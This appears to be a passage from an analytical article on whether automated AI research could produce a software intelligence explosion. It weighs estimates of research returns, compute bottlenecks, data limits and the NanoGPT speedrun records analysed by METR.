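Davidson agreed that the estimate of the limits was especially speculative and removed "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting exactly how big the explosion would be. But he defended the explicit model, which is four lines of code, because it lets readers put in their own numbers. The chain of adjustments does too. For example, a reader who doubts the factor for capability can replace it and see r fall below one, which would be impossible with a bare guess that r is 1.2. The critic is right, though, that running the simulation many times adds no evidence about its inputs.

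In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill likewise blame the disagreement among experts mainly on a lack of strong evidence, and say that empirical work so far has used flawed data and models. More careful adjustments cannot fix one flaw, which concerns training data. Much of the progress in language models came from using text that people had already written, and AI researchers cannot find another source as large as the internet. Davidson called this one of the biggest weaknesses of the model. AI systems would have to make their own training data, which might take a great deal of computing. But existing text teaches many practical skills poorly, so data made for the purpose could work better.

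## Tests of whether the returns transfer to language-model research

There is some evidence on questions that Davidson and Houlden settled largely by judgement. Researchers have estimated how far extra cognitive work can make up for a shortage of chips, retrained old language models to see where the efficiency gains came from, and tracked a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The evidence on chips and scale mostly suggests a lower r than the narrow fields do. The contest results are ambiguous because they fit either an r of about 0.5 or an r with no upper limit, depending on the starting point the analyst chooses.

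### Research on a fixed stock of chips

Take research input as K^e × L^(1−e) again, where e is the weight on computing for experiments. When AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, the thinking L rises in proportion to software efficiency A, while the computing K stays constant. The Jones law then becomes

(1/A) dA/dt = constant × A^((1−e) × lambda − beta)

Growth accelerates only if (1−e) × lambda exceeds beta. Dividing both sides by beta gives the condition

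(1−e) × r > 1

Ho and Whitfill put e between 0.59 and 0.75 and use 0.67, so r would have to exceed three for its adjusted value to exceed one. Their central estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, fall to between 0.4 and 0.6 after the adjustment. The top of their 90% interval for language models, 3.21, falls to 1.07, just above the threshold.

The verdict depends heavily on e:

| Weight on computing (e) | r needed for acceleration | (1−e) × r, vision (r = 1.44) | (1−e) × r, language models (r = 1.9) |
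|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure thinking) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.29 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 0.67 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The figures in the last two columns are probably too high, because both values of r come from counts of papers or authors, which leave out past growth in computing. When Ho and Whitfill counted OpenAI's staff and computing together, r was 0.96, and a third of that is 0.3. Faster software progress would raise r. Epoch AI now guesses that training efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. With the same inputs, tenfold growth gives an r of 2.0, but a third of that is 0.7, still below 1.

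Ho and Whitfill set e equal to computing's share of research spending, which is right only if companies spend on each input in proportion to what it adds. One critic doubted that AI companies come close to doing this. The critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold, although the company spends more on chips. Those guesses imply an e of 0.29, the value in the second row of the table. They are only guesses, but spending could easily be that far out of proportion if companies can't hire good researchers quickly at any wage, or if chip makers give discounts on large orders.

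### Whether thinking can replace computing

The condition also depends on how easily thinking can replace computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, sigma. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that wants to keep its costs down raises its computing per researcher by sigma per cent. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out when progress accelerates on fixed chips for each case:

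| Sigma | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 (computing and thinking replace each other easily) | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1−e) × r above 1 |
| Below 1 (each is of little use without the other) | beta below 0 |

A beta below zero means that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The values of r from chess or vision are therefore irrelevant if sigma is below one.

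They estimated sigma from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, by relating each company's computing per employee to the ratio of wages to computing prices. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had shifted their spending towards it, as they would if computing could substitute for employees.

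Their other model counts experiments as large as each company's largest training runs. Those runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which makes sense if researchers are of little use without large experiments. The estimate of sigma was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If sigma is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

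Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and filled in the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports. Their headcounts include sales and operations staff as well as researchers. Their only figure for the split between research and training was OpenAI's 2024 ratio of one to three, which they applied to every company and year.

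That last assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it holds the number of large experiments constant. Once the regression also controls for training computing, only headcount is left to explain, so a sigma near zero means little more than that headcount did not follow the price of computing. The first estimate is also doubtful, because adding training computing to the regression changed it enormously, which should not have happened if the estimate were right.

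A critic also calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research computing in 2024 at roughly $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion. An error of the same proportion every year would not bias the estimate of sigma, but nobody knows whether the proportion was constant.

Better software might also relax the limit on chips by reducing the computing each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency halves the computing needed both for an experiment and for running an AI researcher, then K and L both double on the same chips, and the condition returns to r above one whatever sigma is. This works only if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability. If they must always test on models as large as the newest one, the saving disappears, because better software also makes the newest model more capable. A company could stop making its largest model more capable for a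 while and use the saved computing for more experiments.

### Gains that grow with scale

Small experiments can replace large ones only if their results hold for large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* calls this a crux of the debate about a software intelligence explosion.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with old and new methods and compared the computation each method needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The older models were LSTMs, which read text one piece at a time and carry a summary forward. The newer ones were Transformers, which can directly relate each piece of a passage to every earlier piece.

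In the revised version of the paper, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation at 10^15 operations and 29 times less at 3 × 10^16, so the saving grew about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in computation. The first version gave savings of 6.3-fold and 26-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the scale of leading training runs in 2023 on the trend they used:

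| Change between 2012 and 2023 | Saving at 1.3 × 10^22 operations |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The better balance between model size and training text came from a 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla scaling, that developers had been training models too large for the amount of text they used. Most of the other innovations saved little computation. A newer activation function, for example, cut it 1.17-fold. The gains also overlapped. The measured effects of four changes to the Transformer multiply to a 3.4-fold gain, but reversing all four at once removed only a 1.3-fold gain.

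The total implies efficiency growth of 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 2.8-fold that Epoch AI's 2024 study found in published results. Data, tokenisers (which split text into pieces) and many small innovations could explain the rest. However, the 352-fold figure extrapolates the curves by about five powers of ten, because the LSTMs in the experiments used less than 10^17 operations. Developers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers but little time on large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

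If these results are roughly right, they undermine the usual measure of output in estimates of r. Suppose a company adopts the Transformer and then makes no further discoveries, but trains on more computation every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would grow about 63% a year measured against LSTMs, and not at all measured against an ordinary Transformer. An analyst who divided the 63% by the growth in authors would get a substantial r even though the company had discovered nothing new. Reruns of chess engines had a milder version of this problem, because the measured gain depended on the strength at which the programs were matched.

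Forethought's September 2026 analysis, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, assumes that progress would be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, which could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) provides a rough check on the factor of one half. It estimates from the same experiments that efficiency at 10^18 operations rose 1.58-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, that is 62% of the rate at the growing frontier, close to the 9/16 (56%) that Davidson and Houlden took from ImageNet. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the two figures come from different fields and methods.

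However, new scale-dependent inventions would still have value if the number of chips were fixed. A company that already trains at 10^23 operations would immediately get the full benefit of another invention like the Transformer. Such inventions are hard to find, because one that helps a large run greatly may look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small one. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

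Chess and SAT researchers can run full-sized tests on ordinary processors. Language-model researchers would have to repeat a frontier training run for an equivalent test, so a fixed stock of chips would limit them much more. If scale dependence is as strong as it looks, the values of r from chess and SAT solving describe research in which full-sized tests, the most compute-intensive step in language-model research, use very little compute.

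### Better data

Some researchers argue that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* presents the AI researcher Beren Millidge's case for this and predicts that progress will slow once developers run out of data. Epoch AI finds much of this persuasive. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. They also spend heavily on training data. Surge AI, which sells it, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

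Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. They scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Over the six years, better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

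Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. That is only slightly more than the 12-fold gain from data alone, and far less than the 44-fold gain that would result if the data gain and the 3.7-fold recipe gain multiplied. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because a regression that adds a fixed effect for each recipe to one for each data collection explains 88% of the variation in scores. That regression used a single training run for each combination, at a smaller scale than the one where they measured the 12-fold gain.

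The experiment probably overstates how much data matters at the frontier. Bad text wastes much of a small model's limited capacity, while a large model has room for almost any text. Many newer recipes are also meant to keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that small runs can't show. Gundlach estimates that better data gave a two- to fourfold gain over a similar period when the amount of text is fixed. By Gundlach's account, GPT-2 was inefficient largely because OpenAI trained it on the same text many times.

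Some apparent savings from data depend partly on which computation is counted. DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of BERT's training computation. Most efficiency estimates count only the small model's training, even though it could not have existed without BERT.

If data drove much of the progress in language models, the estimates from narrow fields measure returns to a different kind of work. SAT and linear programming solvers do not learn from human text. Stockfish trains its network on positions that another engine has evaluated, and programmers can generate as many of those as their computing resources allow. The ImageNet retraining experiment held the 1.28 million images fixed, so it excluded gains from better data by design. None of these records show what returns to expect from work on data, and an author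 count misses the people who write and check the data.

Forethought expects the supply of good data to slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it. Today's developers improve data mostly by extracting what people already know, for example by filtering the web for good writing or paying experts to record how they work. AI systems that surpass the best people would have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought argues that this would make each step of progress harder by about the same proportion, so each could still take less time than the one before. In the Jones law, this means a lower theta, with lambda and beta unchanged. Forethought would be surprised if these effects made the explosion take more than twice as long.

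The weak point is the assumption that the handicap stays constant. Past efficiency gains drew on a large stock of human knowledge, much as mixed-integer solvers became ten times faster in 1998 by using thirty years of neglected theory. The rate at which developers used up that knowledge is poor evidence for how quickly research will get harder once it is gone, and beta could be quite different. On the other hand, Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could improve data by trial and error, training small models on different collections and keeping what works, which takes little insight but does require chips.

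### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a given loss on a given collection of web text as fast as possible, using eight NVIDIA H100 graphics chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2. The hardware, data and target loss never change, so the training time measures efficiency directly, as a rerun experiment does. The speedrun is also one of the few long records of progress within language-model research whose contributors outsiders can identify.

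In April 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the first 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR used an AI model to classify the ideas by origin. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold. Borrowed ideas dominated the first 20 records, and a third of the later ones came from inventions. One invention, the Muon optimizer, has since been used to train frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2.

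The gains look modest beside the 31-fold total after accounting for the years of research behind the borrowed ideas. Gundlach traced GPT-2-style training from 2019 to 2026 and found that efficiency grew about 1.6-fold a year with the data held fixed. That matches the 1.58-fold a year from the laboratory experiments at a similar scale.

METR returned to the contest in July 2026 to estimate the effort behind it. It interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 140 hours on improvements that together made training 9.8% faster. METR also used an AI model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates by 58% to match what the contributors remembered. It concluded that each further 1% of speed took about 16 hours of work, or very roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR warns that the true cost is probably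 higher, because the figure leaves out outside research and time spent thinking or talking about ideas.

A 1% gain cost about $200 up to record 19, when contributors could borrow freely, and then the cost jumped to $2,500. After that, the cost stayed surprisingly flat while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Doubling efficiency seems not to have made further progress harder, which implies a beta of about zero. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

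Its figures allow a rough estimate of r. By record 19, contributors had put in about $50,000 of labour and made training 14 times as fast. By April 2026 the totals were about $250,000 and 33-fold. With lambda at one, the Jones law requires

(33^beta − 1) / (14^beta − 1) = 250,000 / 50,000 = 5

which gives a beta of about 1.9 and an r of about 0.5. Starting the count after record 19 gives a beta near zero instead, and r has no upper limit.

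The early labour is the main reason for the difference. The $50,000 leaves out what other people spent developing the ideas that contributors borrowed. If the research behind those records really cost $140,000, r would be one, and if it cost more, r would be higher. METR found that an invented improvement needed about eight times as much work per 1% as an imported one, so a true cost well above $140,000 is plausible. But other projects used the same ideas, and nobody knows how much of the cost of developing them to count towards the speedrun.

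Before these estimates existed, Thomas Kwa, who led METR's work on how long a task AI agents can complete, used the speedrun in an argument about diminishing returns. Kwa noted that contributors had improved nearly every part of the training process, and concluded that a further gain of about 20-fold in a short time was likely only if AI researchers were vastly faster than people. Kwa also argued that if easy improvements were plentiful, AI companies would get their threefold yearly efficiency gains with little extra effort, but they increase computing fivefold and labour threefold each year to get them. Those growth rates give a naive ratio of 1.0 counting labour alone, and about 0.8 when computing is included with a weight of two thirds.

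One reply was that progress can be very fast without such high returns. Kwa agreed, and suggested that an r of about 0.75 is a better threshold for very fast progress than an r of 1. Another reply was that a small part of the training process should run out of improvements sooner than the whole. Kwa answered that the contest leaves out little apart from scale and data.

Other commentators warned against reading too much into the slowdown at three minutes. Contributors had been borrowing from a fixed stock of published literature. The contest's founder had joined OpenAI around that time, and for a while nobody reviewed new records. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stood near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, largely through unpublished ideas.

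As guides to frontier research, the speedrun and the company data on computing have opposite biases. One speedrun contributor spent about $3,000 on chips for 18 records. If each record took 24 hours of work, the average in the interviews, chips made up about 5% of the combined cost of labour and chips, though counting free and sponsored computing would raise the share a little. A contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." With a weight of 5% on computing, the fixed-chip condition hardly differs from r above one. At OpenAI, computing took more than half of the research budget. The contest measures returns to thinking when a full-sized test takes two minutes, and its founder has said that some of the winning tricks probably won't work on larger models.

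Experiments made up a much larger share of the cost when AI agents did the thinking. In METR's July 2026 runs, agents could spend up to $10,000 each on improving record 78, and experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The best two agents gained 1% to 1.5%, worth one or two typical human contributions. METR attributes the high share partly to its own setup, which gave agents 32 chips at all times, and newer models would probably do better. Still, a high share is to be expected when AI lowers the cost of thinking but not the cost of chips.

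### Results that would decide the question

Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each team improves its software. The values of r from narrow fields would imply acceleration on fixed chips only if e were below 1 − 1/r. This threshold is 0.31 for the vision estimate and 0.47 for the highest of Ho and Whitfill's language-model estimates. If lambda is one, a team with a tenth of the chips would keep about half its pace at an e of 0.3 and about a fifth at 0.67. The experiment would work best if some teams also had many more AI researchers than others, because it could then test whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips.

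To test how much progress depends on human data, developers could freeze the stock of human text and expert examples and let researchers improve only the data that AI systems generate. If efficiency kept growing at nearly the usual pace, the past record would be a reasonable guide to progress beyond human ability. If growth collapsed, that would mean much of the measured r came from using up human knowledge.

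The speedrun will provide a cheaper test as it continues. With lambda at one, r exceeds one if the labour needed for a 1% gain less than doubles each time efficiency doubles. At the current record of 1.4 minutes, a 1% gain costs $2,500 in labour, so if r exceeds one, it should cost less than about $5,000 when the record reaches 0.7 minutes. A higher cost would put r below one even where experiments are cheap, and AI companies with a fixed stock of chips could hardly expect a higher r.

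Even a good result in the contest would not show whether the improvements work at larger scales. Researchers would have to measure how much computation each improvement that wins in small runs saves at 10^18, 10^20 and 10^22 operations, and only a few companies have enough chips to do this. If the savings stayed roughly constant, small experiments could stand in for large ones and the narrow fields would be a fair comparison. If most savings vanished as runs grew, or the largest savings appeared only in the largest runs, r would depend on how many frontier-sized runs a company could afford.
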